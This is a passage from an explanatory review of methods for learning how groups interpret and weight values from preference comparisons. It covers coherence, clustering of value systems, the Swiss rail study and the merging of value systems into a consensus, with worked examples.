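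Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used this measure in simulations of two societies, one of 15 firefighters and one of 28 car drivers. The agents said only which of two sequences was better or that they were equal. The new method kept collecting comparisons of new behaviour as it learned. On comparisons set aside for testing, its coherence for the firefighters was 0.97 for professionalism and 0.95 for proximity. For the drivers it was 0.89 for achievement (reaching the destination), 0.88 for safety and 0.75 for comfort. An earlier method that learned from a fixed set of comparisons scored only 0.63 for comfort.

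All the agents in each society shared the same true grounding, so a coherence of 1 was possible. The shortfall on comfort is therefore due to a failure to learn, not to disagreement among the agents. In a real group, either could cause a score of 0.75.

When many people judge the same pairs, their disagreement can be separated from errors in learning. If 90% of them give the same answer on each pair, no grounding can score above 0.90. A learned grounding that scores 0.75 then falls short by 0.10 because people disagree and by another 0.15 because of poor learning.

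### What the average hides

Suppose 90 people in a group of 100 agree with the grounding on every pair, and the other ten disagree with it on every pair. Coherence is 0.90, the same as if all 100 people disagreed with the grounding on one pair in ten. The grounding is a decent approximation for everyone in the second case, but in the first it is the opposite of what ten people mean.

Averaging over values makes the ten even harder to detect. If they reverse one value out of ten and agree about the other nine, the coherence of the whole grounding is 0.99. Reporting each value separately, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do, gives a coherence of 0.90 for the disputed value but still doesn't show who disagrees.

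Testing by group could reveal the dissenters if the tester happens to choose the right groups. But if the 100 people are split evenly between two hospitals, with five dissenters in each, both hospitals score 0.90 and nothing looks wrong. It is safer to calculate a score for each person first and look for groups afterwards, which in this example would give 90 scores of 1 and ten of 0.

Real scores would also reflect careless mistakes. If everyone shares the grounding but has a 10% chance of a slip on each of ten questions, about seven people in 100 will score 0.7 or lower. One person's low score is therefore weak evidence that they mean something different. The evidence is much stronger if several low scorers depart from the grounding on the same pairs. The tester could also fit a second grounding to half of these people's answers and see whether it predicts the other half better than the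 shared grounding does.

A worst-group score is useful as a warning, but it is a poor target for optimisation. When two groups rank every pair in opposite order, a grounding that agrees with one group on a share x of the pairs agrees with the other on 1 − x. The worst-group score is then highest when x is 0.5, so maximising it selects a grounding that disagrees with each group on half the pairs.

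### Why perfect coherence is not enough

Even a coherence of 1 doesn't guarantee that a grounding is usable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove this with one agent, two values and three alternatives. From best to worst, the agent ranks the alternatives e1, e3, e2 on value 1 and e2, e3, e1 on value 2. Overall, it prefers e1 to e2 and e2 to e3.

Here are two groundings, with the score on value 1 given first:

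| Alternative | Grounding A | Grounding B |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| e2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| e3 | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) |

Both match every judgement the agent made about a single value, so both have a coherence of 1.

With grounding A, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give totals of 0.6 for e1, 0.4 for e2 and 0.3 for e3, which matches the agent's overall ranking. With grounding B, no weights can produce that ranking, because preferring e1 to e2 requires w_1 > w_2, while preferring e2 to e3 requires w_2 > 0.3w_1 + 0.7w_2, which simplifies to w_2 > w_1.

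The same calculation works for any scores (a, b) for e3 between 0 and 1. The agent needs w_1 > w_2 and w_2(1 − b) > a·w_1, so the ratio w_1/w_2 must be greater than 1 and less than (1 − b)/a. Such a ratio exists only if a + b < 1. Grounding A allows any w_1 between 0.5 and 0.7. If a and b were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, half of the perfectly coherent groundings would fail.

The agent's answers about single values give only the order, but the weighted sum also depends on the size of the gaps. A program that chose a coherent grounding before searching for weights might pick B and report that the agent has no linear value system.

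Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore fit the grounding and the weights together. They put coherence first, so the program looks among the groundings that best fit the single-value judgements for one that can reproduce people's overall preferences with suitable weights. In practice, it adds a penalty for getting single-value judgements wrong and raises it whenever coherence drops below the best level so far.

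In a test on Swiss rail passengers' choices, using value labels generated from rules about the trains, fitting the grounding first and then one set of weights reproduced 75.0% of their choices on average. Fitting both together reproduced 80.7%. Coherence was 1 in both cases.

### Can overall preferences leak into the meaning of a value?

Using people's choices to help decide what the values mean risks changing a value's meaning just to make the weighted sum fit. Suppose grounding B is correct for the earlier agent with three alternatives. The agent thinks e3 is fairly good on value 2, at 0.7, but ranks it last because it is a compromise, and the agent dislikes compromises. Joint fitting can't represent that dislike, so it would lower e3's score on value 2 to about 0.3, match every answer and report perfect coherence.

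Something like this may have happened with the rail passengers. The rules labelled a train as more comfortable if it ran more often and needed fewer changes. In the 28% of cases where one train ran more often but the other needed fewer changes, the rules gave no label, so the program could rank the two in either order. When it used one value system for everyone, it gave comfort a weight of 0.99. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the program used the unlabelled cases to get this result. If so, "comfort" could partly mean whatever the passengers had chosen. The size of the scores wasn't fixed either, so the weight alone doesn't prove that comfort decided everything.

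The leak is clearer in a version with a small, fixed penalty. It reproduced 89.5% of choices, but coherence fell to 0.64 for time, 0.90 for cost and 0.95 for comfort. A model that ignored the values reproduced about 96% of choices, with coherence of around 0.5 or less on every value. Across these models, the "time" score reflected time less closely as choice predictions improved.

Raising the penalty prevents the program from contradicting a judgement that someone has made, but it can't protect pairs that nobody has judged, or the size of the gaps. Graded answers would fix the size of the gaps before the program uses any overall choices. Another check is to fit the grounding twice, using the same single-value judgements but the overall choices of two different sets of people. If the meaning of comfort changes between the two fits, it depends partly on the overall choices.

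### Should the whole group share one grounding?

A shared grounding is useful mainly because it makes agents' weights comparable. It also saves effort, because many people's answers can be combined into one set of scores, so each person has to judge only some of the pairs.

Both of these are reasons to want a shared grounding, but neither shows that people agree. To argue that they do, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues appeal to socialisation, the process by which people pick up values from the society they grow up in. This supports a shared grounding among people with similar backgrounds, but it is also a reason to expect people from different backgrounds to differ. The researchers accept that the assumption of a shared grounding may fail in multicultural societies.

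Medicine is their main example of near-agreement on meanings, for which they cite Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. The profession has settled definitions of the four principles, and the Barcelona doctors' norms for autonomy were close to those in the literature. But justice is defined as treating everyone fairly, which leaves most of its meaning open. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also hope to use their questionnaire to compare what the principles mean in different hospitals, countries and cultures, which suggests that it is not yet known how far those meanings agree.

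A shared grounding can badly misreport what a minority cares about if its members mean something different by a value. Suppose the ten dissenters care about safety more than anything else, but rank the roads for safety in the opposite order to everyone else. They will choose roads that score as dangerous under the shared grounding. Weights can't be negative in this model, so the program's best fit gives them a safety weight near zero, and the people who care most about safety would be recorded as not caring about it.

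A designer can still impose a grounding for a limited purpose. For example, a transport department might publicly define sustainability in litres of fuel and use that definition to choose its projects. The department would mislead people if it used the same scores to report how much residents value sustainability.

### What a designer can do about a disputed value

As with fairness and the wind farm, a designer could split "security" in the dispute over gun laws into "fewer people get shot" and "people can defend themselves". The two sides may then differ only in how much weight they give each one. Splitting won't settle whether a law would reduce shootings, and it takes time. In the society simulations, every value required another 200 comparisons from each agent, half of them for testing, which is far more than most volunteers would tolerate.

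**Narrowing the context** may make a shared grounding easier to build. People may find it easier to agree on what safety means for cycling to school than on what it means in general, but the grounding then applies to fewer decisions. The Barcelona team instead chose patient criteria general enough for any medical department, because they wanted results that would generalize.

A common method is to score the worst alternative 0 and the best 1, but the scores then depend on which alternatives are on the list. If three routes take 30, 40 and 50 minutes, they score 1, 0.5 and 0 for speed. Adding a route that takes 130 minutes changes these scores to 1, 0.9 and 0.8. Speed now counts for a fifth as much in comparisons between the original routes, even though its weight is the same and nobody would take the new route. Fixed reference points avoid this. For safety, the designer could choose two familiar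 roads and define their scores as 0 and 1.

**The group of 90 and the group of ten could keep separate groundings.** Coherence would then be 1 in both. Their weights on the disputed value would no longer be comparable, but their overall rankings would be, because discordance depends only on the order of the alternatives. If everyone has a private grounding, though, coherence can reach 1 just because the software has memorised each person's answers. An extra grounding should therefore have to predict judgements that the software hasn't seen. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave groundings for individual agents to future work.

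The separation doesn't have to cover every value. If a hospital's staff agree about what counts as harm but not about what counts as justice, the hospital could use one set of scores for non-maleficence and two for justice.

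## How many value systems does it take to describe a society?

Once a group has a shared grounding, somebody still has to decide how many sets of weights to store. A rail company with 388 passengers could store one set for all of them, which would be easy to understand but would give poor recommendations to passengers with unusual priorities. Storing a separate set for each passenger would fit their past choices better, but nobody could make sense of all 388 sets, and weights based on only a few choices per person would partly reflect noise.

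Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues look for something in between. They describe a society by a shared grounding, some number L of value systems built on it, and an assignment of each agent to one of them. L can be anything from 1 to the number of agents. Agents with the same value system have to choose alike, but they don't have to know each other or agree on anything.

### Measuring the trade-off

**Representativeness** is how well the assigned value systems reproduce the agents' overall preferences:

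representativeness = 1 − (1/|J|) × Σ_j d_j

Here J is the set of agents, and d_j is the share of agent j's comparisons that j's assigned value system orders differently.

**Conciseness** is the discordance between the two most similar value systems in the description:

conciseness = the smallest d(l, l′) for any two different value systems l and l′

A conciseness of 0 means that two of the value systems order every compared pair the same way, so one of them is redundant. Conciseness is undefined when there is only one value system. The name is slightly misleading, because the formula measures how different the value systems are, and their number affects it only indirectly.

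To balance the two, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues look for the description with the highest value of

conciseness / (1 − representativeness)

This score adapts the Dunn index, a standard score for clusterings that divides the smallest distance between clusters by the largest distance within any cluster. It replaces the largest distance with an average, so a few badly represented agents have little effect on the result.

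Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) instead minimise (1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness). They made the change because conciseness often falls to nearly 0 and because they wanted representativeness to count for more.

The two formulas can favour different numbers of groups. Suppose ten drivers compare the three routes from the earlier example. Six rank the routes 2-3-1, one ranks them 2-1-3, and three rank them 1-3-2. Each driver answers carelessly 5% of the time.

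| Value systems used | Representativeness | Conciseness | 2025 ratio (higher is better) | 2026 ratio (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 1 only | 0.65 | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| 2, 3, 1 and 1, 3, 2 | 0.92 | 1 | 12.5 | 0.040 |
| All three | 0.95 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 0.038 |

The 2025 ratio is best with two groups, and the 2026 ratio is narrowly best with three. Without the careless answers, three value systems would fit perfectly, and the 2025 ratio would require dividing by zero.

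The 2025 ratio also gives two groups an advantage. Two value systems can disagree about every pair, so their conciseness can reach 1. With three value systems and no ties, at least two must agree about each pair because there are only two possible orders, so their conciseness can't exceed 2/3.

### How the algorithm forms groups

The best weights for a group depend on who is in it, and the best group for an agent depends on the weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues alternate between the two problems, a standard technique called expectation-maximisation:

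1. Start with a rough grounding and several sets of weights.
2. Assign each agent to the value system that best fits that agent's choices.
3. Keep the groups fixed, and adjust the weights and the grounding to fit the members' choices better.
4. Go back to step 2 and repeat.

Suppose the program starts on the ten drivers with efficiency weights of 0.6 and 0.8, which give the rankings 2, 1, 3 and 1, 2, 3. The six drivers who rank the routes 2, 3, 1 and the one who ranks them 2, 1, 3 are closer to the first ranking, so they form the first group. The other three are closer to the second ranking and form the second group. Six of the seven drivers in the first group prefer route 3 to route 1, so the program lowers that group's weight below 0.5. Everyone in the second group prefers route 3 to route 2, so the program raises that group's weight above 0.86. On the next pass nobody changes group, and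 the program has found the two-group description in the table.

Step 3 also has to keep the value systems distinct. Conciseness counts disagreements, so it jumps when a pair changes order but otherwise doesn't respond to small adjustments. The program therefore uses a smooth substitute that measures the distance between two value systems' predicted choice probabilities. The rising penalties that put coherence first also apply at this step, so the program can't freely redefine a value to make the groups fit.

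Repeating these steps can still lead to a poor result. For example, two of three value systems might both end up representing passengers who care about comfort, leaving the third to represent everyone else. Small adjustments may not fix this.

To escape such results, the program keeps several candidate descriptions in memory. For three groups, it kept five candidates and ran for 200 rounds. In each round, it picks a candidate, favouring the better ones, and sometimes alters it at random. The chance of an alteration started at 20%. An alteration either removes a group and spreads its members among the remaining groups, or creates a new group and moves randomly chosen agents into it. It also adds noise to the weights and the grounding. The program then refines the candidate with the steps above and, when the memory is full, discards the worst one.

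The program still used as many groups as it was allowed in every test, whether Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues set the maximum at 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 or 12. This happens because an agent switches to an extra value system if it fits even slightly better than the old one, however similar the two are.

### The Swiss train study

They tested the grouping method on the same Swiss rail choices they used to test joint fitting. According to R Documentation's *apollo_swissRouteChoiceData*, the data come from a stated-choice survey, in which people say which of the described options they would choose. Each of 388 travellers made nine choices between two routes, 3,492 in total. The survey listed each route's travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the time between trains).

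Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that the values guiding these choices were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. Three value systems reproduced 84.5% of the choices, averaged over ten runs with different random starting points, compared with 80.7% for a single value system.

| Group | Weights on time, cost and comfort | Travellers | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | about 262 | 86.5% |
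| Time | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | about 88 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | about 38 | 81.6% |

The paper gives the conciseness of this description as 0.429 in its table and 46.1% in its text. The table's figure is probably right, because 0.429 / (1 − 0.845) is about 2.77, which matches the ratio reported beside it.

A conciseness of 0.429 means that even the two most similar value systems order 43% of the pairs differently. This is a large separation, since the maximum for three groups is 67%. Some of it may come from the survey, because stated-choice surveys usually ask people to trade one advantage for another. They rarely offer a train that is faster, cheaper and more comfortable than the alternative, since the answer would reveal little. The value systems would disagree less often if the list included many such easy choices.

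### Does the study show that there are three groups?

The researchers settled on three value systems by their own judgement, and neither the algorithm nor the formula determined that number. Their ratio was best with two groups, but two value systems reproduced only 81.5% of choices, hardly more than a single value system did. They chose three because the improvement was easier to see there, which is a sensible reason.

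The improvement from one group to three is also small, at 3.8 percentage points, or about a third of one choice out of each traveller's nine. However, an average can hide a larger benefit to a minority. If the whole gain went to the roughly 126 travellers outside the comfort group, it would amount to about one extra correct choice each.

A more serious problem is that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe no held-out choices in this study. The program used a traveller's nine choices to pick that traveller's group, then counted how many of the same nine choices the group's value system reproduced. Adding value systems makes some improvement inevitable, because it gives every traveller more chances of a lucky match.

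A rough calculation shows how much chance could contribute to the reported gain. Suppose all 388 travellers share one value system, which matches each choice with probability 0.807. Now add a second value system that orders each pair differently with probability 0.43. Over nine choices, the second system will fit about 5% of the travellers better by chance. Reassigning them to it raises the average number of choices matched per traveller by about 0.07. Adding two such systems could raise the average by nearly 0.15, about two-fifths of the reported gain, even though neither describes anyone's real priorities. The true effect of chance could be larger, because the program also adjusts the added systems to fit the people assigned to them.

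Some travellers probably do have different priorities, though. The program put about 126 of them outside the main group, while in this calculation luck alone would make the rival value systems fit only about 40 better than the shared one.

A better test would assign each traveller to a group using six of their choices and then predict the other three choices. If three value systems predicted those choices no better than a single one did, the extra groups would be of little use.

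Dividing a society into groups with different value systems may not improve forecasts. In *Flexibility without foresight*, Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025) use theoretical arguments and two case studies to argue that statistical models that let preferences vary between people, including models with a few hidden groups, usually fit existing data better but don't forecast better, unless the forecast for a person draws on that person's earlier choices. The groups might therefore help an app advise a returning passenger but not help a rail company predict how many strangers will use a new line.

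### Groups or a smooth spread?

Choice researchers have a standard tool for this kind of problem, the latent class model. It also gives each group its own weights, but it estimates the probability that a person belongs to each group. Choice Modelling Academy's *Latent class models* (2025), a set of course slides, points out that adding classes always improves the fit. It recommends starting with two, adding more gradually, and comparing the results by how meaningful they are and by scores that penalise complexity. One of these is the Bayesian information criterion:

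BIC = k ln n − 2 × log-likelihood

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of choices, and a lower score is better.

The statistical package Apollo includes the Swiss survey, with example results for the same 388 travellers and 3,492 choices. In Apollo's *LC no covariates output* (2025), a model with two classes splits the travellers almost evenly, 51% to 49%. One class is much more sensitive to cost, and the other would pay about 2.7 times as much to save the same amount of time.

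This is quite different from a society in which two-thirds of people care almost entirely about comfort. The results suggest that the boundaries between groups depend a lot on the method. They don't strictly contradict each other, since one model has two groups and the other has three, and the Apollo model uses the four route features directly.

The cost-sensitive class also reacts more strongly to all four features. In this kind of model, that can mean its members answered more consistently. The two classes may therefore differ partly in how carefully people answered, which has nothing to do with their values.

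Apollo's *MMNL preference space output* (2025) fits a model without groups, in which the importance of each feature varies continuously from person to person. It has 8 parameters and a BIC of 2,957, compared with 10 parameters and a BIC of 3,206 for the two-class model. The difference strongly favours continuous variation, although a model with more classes might have done better than the one with two.

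If priorities do vary smoothly, there may be no definite number of value systems among the travellers. A clothing company can reasonably sell small, medium and large even though people's sizes vary continuously. Similarly, three value systems could be convenient for designing tickets even if many passengers fall near the boundaries.

### What do the group names mean?

In the Swiss study, all the labels came from the researchers' rules, and nobody asked travellers what comfort means to them. The coherence of 1.000 therefore shows only that the program learned the rules, and is no evidence that travellers agree on what comfort means.

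The comfort group is the hardest to interpret, because the program could use price or speed to score comfort wherever the rules gave no label. The 262 travellers in it may simply be the majority, whose fairly ordinary mix of priorities ended up in the comfort score. A rail company that took the name literally might spend money on reducing changes when many of these passengers would have preferred cheaper tickets.

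The groups also changed when the program was less constrained in how it defined the values. With a small, fixed penalty for contradicting the labels, the three groups had 166, 149 and 73 members. The largest split its weight almost equally between cost and comfort. No group gave time a weight above 0.12, so the group of 88 travellers who cared mainly about time no longer appeared.

This version reproduced 86.4% of choices with three value systems but 89.5% with one. Three value systems should never do worse at this, because all three could be identical to the single one, so the program had evidently not found the best solution for three groups. In the main experiments, a single value system received 5,000 training steps and each multi-group candidate only about 1,000, so three groups might achieve more on the same data than the reported gain from 80.7% to 84.5%.

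The model that ignored the value labels treated the whole society as one agent, yet it reproduced 96.4% of the choices. The travellers may hardly disagree, but they also judged different pairs of trips, so their answers rarely conflict directly and a flexible model could have memorised many of them. The networks in the main experiments had about 2,700 adjustable numbers in total, not many fewer than the 3,492 choices.

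Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that the travellers' preferences are too complex for a weighted sum of simple values. That may be true, but memorisation would produce the same result. Testing the model on new choices would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Values or circumstances?

The program did not use each traveller's trip purpose, so the researchers could check afterwards whether purpose was related to the groups. Business travellers were over-represented by 142.7% in the time group, and shoppers by 92.3% in the cost group. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues see this as a sign that the groups reflect real intentions.

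These percentages represent small numbers of people. About 23% of the time group were travelling on business, compared with 9% of all travellers. That is around 20 people where about 8 would be expected, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. In the cost group, 16% were shopping, compared with 8% overall. That is about six people instead of three, which could easily be due to chance. The pattern appeared consistently across the ten runs, but they all used the same 388 people, so they aren't independent confirmations.

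Even the business result may be weak evidence about values. Someone travelling to a meeting may have a fixed arrival time and an employer who pays for the ticket. The same person might take the slow, cheap train at the weekend. R Documentation describes purpose as a property of the trip, and each traveller in the data has only one purpose for all nine choices. The study therefore can't show whether a traveller in the time group generally cares more about time or would join the cost group when going shopping.

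Income creates a similar difficulty. The cost group's average income was 9.4% below the overall average, and its members were less likely to have a car available. A person with less money gives up more by spending the same amount, so two people with the same values but different incomes could make different choices about an expensive ticket.

Apollo's *LC with covariates output* (2025) adds commuting and car availability to the two-class model as predictors of a traveller's class. Commuting was not a statistically significant predictor, and the BIC rose from 3,206 to 3,216, so the two predictors did not improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity. This is a limited check because the model did not include business or shopping trips, where the Swiss study found its largest differences.

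The simplest way to separate values from circumstances would be to ask the same people about several kinds of trip. If their priorities stayed the same whatever the purpose, an app could reasonably store one value system per person; otherwise, it would do better to ask the purpose of each trip.

### Groups of agents that act over time

In the 2026 study, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended the method to sequences of actions, where an agent needs a plan for every situation as well as a ranking of options. They tested it on the two simulated societies from the coherence tests, so they knew the true number of value systems.

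The 15 firefighters had five value systems, each held by three agents, and the 28 drivers had 14, each held by two. The drivers cross a grid of roads, where safety means respecting pedestrians and comfort means avoiding bumpy areas.

The new method starts with groups based on a fixed set of comparisons. It then learns how to act on each group's value system. Agents see examples of the resulting behaviour and say which sequence they prefer overall and which better promotes each value. The method uses their answers to help correct the grounding, the weights and the groups.

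The researchers compared the method with two others. One, a version of the train-study algorithm, uses only the fixed comparisons. The other, PbMORL, learns behaviour for many possible weights but doesn't form groups, so the researchers gave it evenly spaced sets of weights and assigned each agent to the set that fit it best. This time they set aside half of each agent's original comparisons for testing.

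| Society | Method | Groups found | Representativeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, 5 value systems | Fixed comparisons | 2 | 0.915 | 0.163 |
| | PbMORL | 2 to 4 | 0.922 | 0.067 |
| | New method | 4 or 5 | 0.968 | 0.049 |
| Drivers, 14 value systems | Fixed comparisons | 1 to 5 | 0.771 | 0.051 |
| | PbMORL | 5 to 9 | 0.890 | 0.031 |
| | New method | 4 to 6 | 0.908 | 0.044 |

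The new method represented both societies best. It reproduced about 91% of the drivers' held-out preferences with only four to six groups, so a few groups can describe a society well even when the true number of value systems is much larger.

Which description is best overall still depends on the formula. The new method does best in both societies by the 2026 ratio. But applying the 2025 ratio to the table's averages for the firefighters gives 1.9 for the fixed-comparison method and 1.5 for the new one. By that ratio, two groups would have been a better description than four or five, although there were actually five.

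The new version no longer uses the maximum number of groups, which was 10 for the firefighters and 15 for the drivers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues added a rule that merges two groups if their weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value. This removes obvious duplicates, but the difference in weights is a poor measure of discordance. In the route example, the rule would separate the agents at 0.05 and 0.45, who agree completely, and merge those at 0.72 and 0.74, who don't. A rule based on discordance would avoid both mistakes.

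The number of groups still varied between runs. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect this is because different weights often produced nearly the same preferences, especially for the firefighters, so the program had little basis for choosing one set of groups over another.

### When different value systems lead to the same behaviour

In some runs, two of the learned value systems ranked sequences differently but led to the same behaviour, like the two drivers who both take the motorway but disagree about the second-best route. A designer who only needs the agents to act could merge the two groups. Keeping them separate would be safer if the agents' first choice might become unavailable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave open whether their algorithm should merge such groups.

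More worryingly, a high representativeness score doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The fixed-comparison method reproduced 91.5% of the firefighters' held-out preferences but led to useless behaviour. The most that any agent could lose by using the learned behaviours in place of the best ones was 46.7 with this method and 0.17 with the new one. A program that tries to maximise learned scores may find sequences that are unlike any in the original comparisons and whose scores are badly wrong. Asking about the program's own behaviour exposes these errors.

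The agents have to answer many questions, though. The settings for the firefighter simulation have 11 agents each judge 300 pairs every 500 steps, over 200,000 steps. That comes to about 88,000 pairs per firefighter, and each pair requires one overall judgement and two about single values. The researchers acknowledge that real applications would need far fewer questions.

Because all the agents in each simulation shared one true grounding, they differed only in their weights. Among real people, the program could wrongly count a difference in meaning as an extra value system. For example, it might create a separate group for the ten dissenters who reverse the safety ranking, even if their weights matched everyone else's. Calculating coherence for each group separately would reveal the mistake, because the small group's coherence on safety would be close to 0.

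## Should differing value systems be merged into one?

A town council may have to choose one energy policy even if it takes three value systems to describe its residents well. Some researchers therefore try to compute a **consensus value system**, a single value system that represents the whole group.

### Weights, interpretations or rankings

If people share a grounding, meaning they understand the values in the same way, merging their weights is enough. If they understand the values differently, their scores have to be merged too. Voting on the options requires merging only the final rankings.

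These approaches can give opposite results. Suppose Ana and Ben have to decide what to build on an empty plot, and each scores the options out of 10 for safety and fairness.

| | Weights on safety, fairness | Park's scores | Library's scores | Park's total | Library's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9, 0.1 | 10, 0 | 2, 10 | 9 | 2.8 |
| Ben | 0.1, 0.9 | 0, 10 | 10, 2 | 9 | 2.8 |
| Average of the two | 0.5, 0.5 | 5, 5 | 6, 6 | 5 | 6 |

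Both of them strongly prefer the park, so it would win any vote. But if we average their weights and their scores separately, the resulting value system ranks the library above the park.

There is a case for the library even though Ana and Ben both want the park, because their reasons contradict each other. Ana wants the park because she thinks it is safe, and Ben wants it because he thinks it is dangerous. If safety means the number of accidents, at least one of them is wrong, and pooling their estimates may be sensible. If they just mean different things by safety, it is hard to see why they should get a building that neither of them wants.

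Abia and colleagues argue that this kind of merging differs from voting. A voting method could combine people's rankings of values, but each value also comes with judgements about actions. If two people both rank security first but disagree about guns, the consensus will also rank security first. It will average their judgements about guns, and the result may suit neither of them.

One proposal is to merge interpretations of a value only when people's views are fairly close. When views are opposed, everyone could state their priorities using one set of definitions, or the consensus could leave out the disputed value. Leaving it out is honest, but if two people both care most about security and disagree about what it means, their consensus would offer no guidance on it.

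Abia and colleagues also think the merger should depend on how the result will be used. Under their principle of "minimal decision divergence", the best consensus is the one whose decisions are closest to those the individuals would make. That would favour the park. The principle is still a proposal, and the computation gets harder as the number of possible actions grows. It may also not settle the weights, since many different weights can lead to the same decisions. A council that used it could therefore defend choosing the park more easily than it could defend any particular claim about how much its residents care about safety.

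### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Merging final rankings has a well-known difficulty. Suppose three routes are each best on one value: route 1 scores 1 for speed, route 2 scores 1 for fuel, route 3 scores 1 for scenery, and all their other scores are 0. Three drivers have these weights:

- 0.6 on speed, 0.3 on fuel and 0.1 on scenery, which gives the ranking 1, 2, 3
- 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, which gives 2, 3, 1
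- 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, which gives 3, 1, 2.

Two of the three drivers prefer route 1 to route 2, two prefer route 2 to route 3, and two prefer route 3 to route 1. Majority voting on pairs of routes therefore produces a cycle.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no other voting rule fully escapes such problems. When there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking and also meet three conditions:

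- If everyone prefers A to B, the group does too.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

The theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone, so it doesn't rule out merging value systems. If people's scores are comparable, a group can add them up, and the sum meets all three conditions, provided the second condition allows the group to use the scores of A and B as well as their order. In the example, each route's scores from the three drivers add up to 1.0, so the routes tie, which seems right for a symmetrical disagreement.

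The scores must be comparable between people, though. If one driver's scores were ten times as large as everyone else's, that driver would decide almost every result. Amartya Sen, whose extension of Arrow's framework Abia and colleagues recommend, showed that Arrow's impossibility result holds even with numerical scores if nobody can compare one person's scores with another's. A shared grounding and a fixed scale provide part of this comparability, but someone still has to decide that a unit of one person's total counts as much as a unit of another's.

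Circles also can't occur when a group shares a grounding with only two values, because each pair of routes then switches order at most once as the weight on speed rises. With an odd number of drivers, the majority therefore ranks the routes exactly as the driver with the median weight does.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) applies Arrow's result to AI. It concedes that Arrow's conditions don't transfer directly to training methods that use numerical rewards, but takes his "core insight" to be that no way of combining different preferences is neutral between values. This claim is probably true, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, and it wouldn't show that all ways of combining preferences are equally bad.

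### Merging by distance

Lera-Leri and colleagues developed what was, according to Abia and colleagues, the only method for merging whole value systems as of 2025. It looks for the consensus with the smallest total distance from the individuals. For a single number, such as the weight on one value, it picks the x that minimises

(s_1|x_1 − x|^p + ... + s_n|x_n − x|^p)^(1/p)

Here x_i is agent i's number and s_i is that agent's influence. The method does this for every score to get the consensus interpretation, and does the same separately for the preferences between values.

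The parameter p controls how much large distances matter. When p is 1 and everyone has equal influence, the merged value is the median. When p is 2, it is the mean. As p goes to infinity, only the largest distance counts, and the merged value is halfway between the two extremes. Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian.

Suppose five drivers give efficiency weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9.

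| p | Consensus weight | Average distance from a driver | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| ∞ | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The egalitarian weight of 0.55 isn't close to any driver's own weight. It also doesn't help the fifth driver much on the original three routes, which are the city centre (1), the motorway (2) and the invented route (3). The four drivers with low weights rank the routes 2, 3, 1, and the fifth ranks them 1, 3, 2. A weight of 0.55 ranks them 2, 1, 3, which matches no driver's ranking. The fifth driver's discordance with the consensus falls from 1 to 2/3, but the recommended route is still the motorway, which that driver ranks last.

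The labels "utilitarian" and "egalitarian" are a little misleading, because a utilitarian wants the greatest total welfare, but a consensus can be close to someone's weights without giving them a route they like.

Agents also gain more by exaggerating when p is high. If the fifth driver claimed a weight of 1, the egalitarian consensus would rise to 0.60 and the mean to 0.38, but the median would stay at 0.20.

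With three or more values, the median can produce circular preferences, because the method merges each entry in the agents' tables of value preferences separately. If the three drivers in the voting example filled in such tables, the consensus at p = 1 would rank speed above fuel, fuel above scenery and scenery above speed. This is the kind of circle that Arrow's conditions are meant to exclude, but among values rather than routes.

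### A consensus for Europe

Lera-Leri and colleagues applied the method to the 34 countries, using the weights and scores for religiosity and permissiveness they had taken from the European Values Study. They ran it once with equal influence for every country and once with each country's influence proportional to its population.

The figures in the table come from the 2024 version of Lera-Leri and colleagues' paper. The last column shows the sum of the consensus scores for adoption by homosexual couples, each multiplied by its consensus weight.

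| Influence | p | Weight on religiosity | Overall score for adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 0.504 | −0.17 |
| Equal | 2 | 0.535 | −0.13 |
| By population | 1 | 0.444 | 0.11 |
| By population | 2 | 0.495 | −0.03 |
| Either | ∞ | 0.580 | −0.12 |

The "European" view of adoption is positive in one row and negative in the others, although every row uses the same data. Populous countries such as Germany, France and Great Britain are relatively permissive, so counting people instead of countries changes the result at p = 1. The overall score for divorce is less sensitive to these choices and is positive in every row.

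At p = ∞, population has no effect. The consensus weight of 0.58 is halfway between Georgia's 0.94 and the Czech Republic's 0.22, and the other 32 countries don't affect it. Calling this the fairest result for Europeans is strange, since Georgia has fewer than five million people.

Lera-Leri and colleagues say that a decision-maker has to choose p, and they suggest plotting how far each consensus lies from the utilitarian and egalitarian extremes. In the population-weighted case, the consensus at p = 2.5 was closer to the egalitarian extreme for the scores but slightly closer to the utilitarian one for the weights. Someone who wants a broadly egalitarian consensus may therefore need a different p for the scores than for the weights.

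### The Dutch energy consultation

In 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân consulted its residents on energy policy. Participants divided 100 points among six options and explained their choices. The options were to let the municipality take the lead, let residents generate their own energy, let the market decide, put large-scale generation in a few places, have the area specialise in storage, or make it a major energy supplier to the rest of the country.

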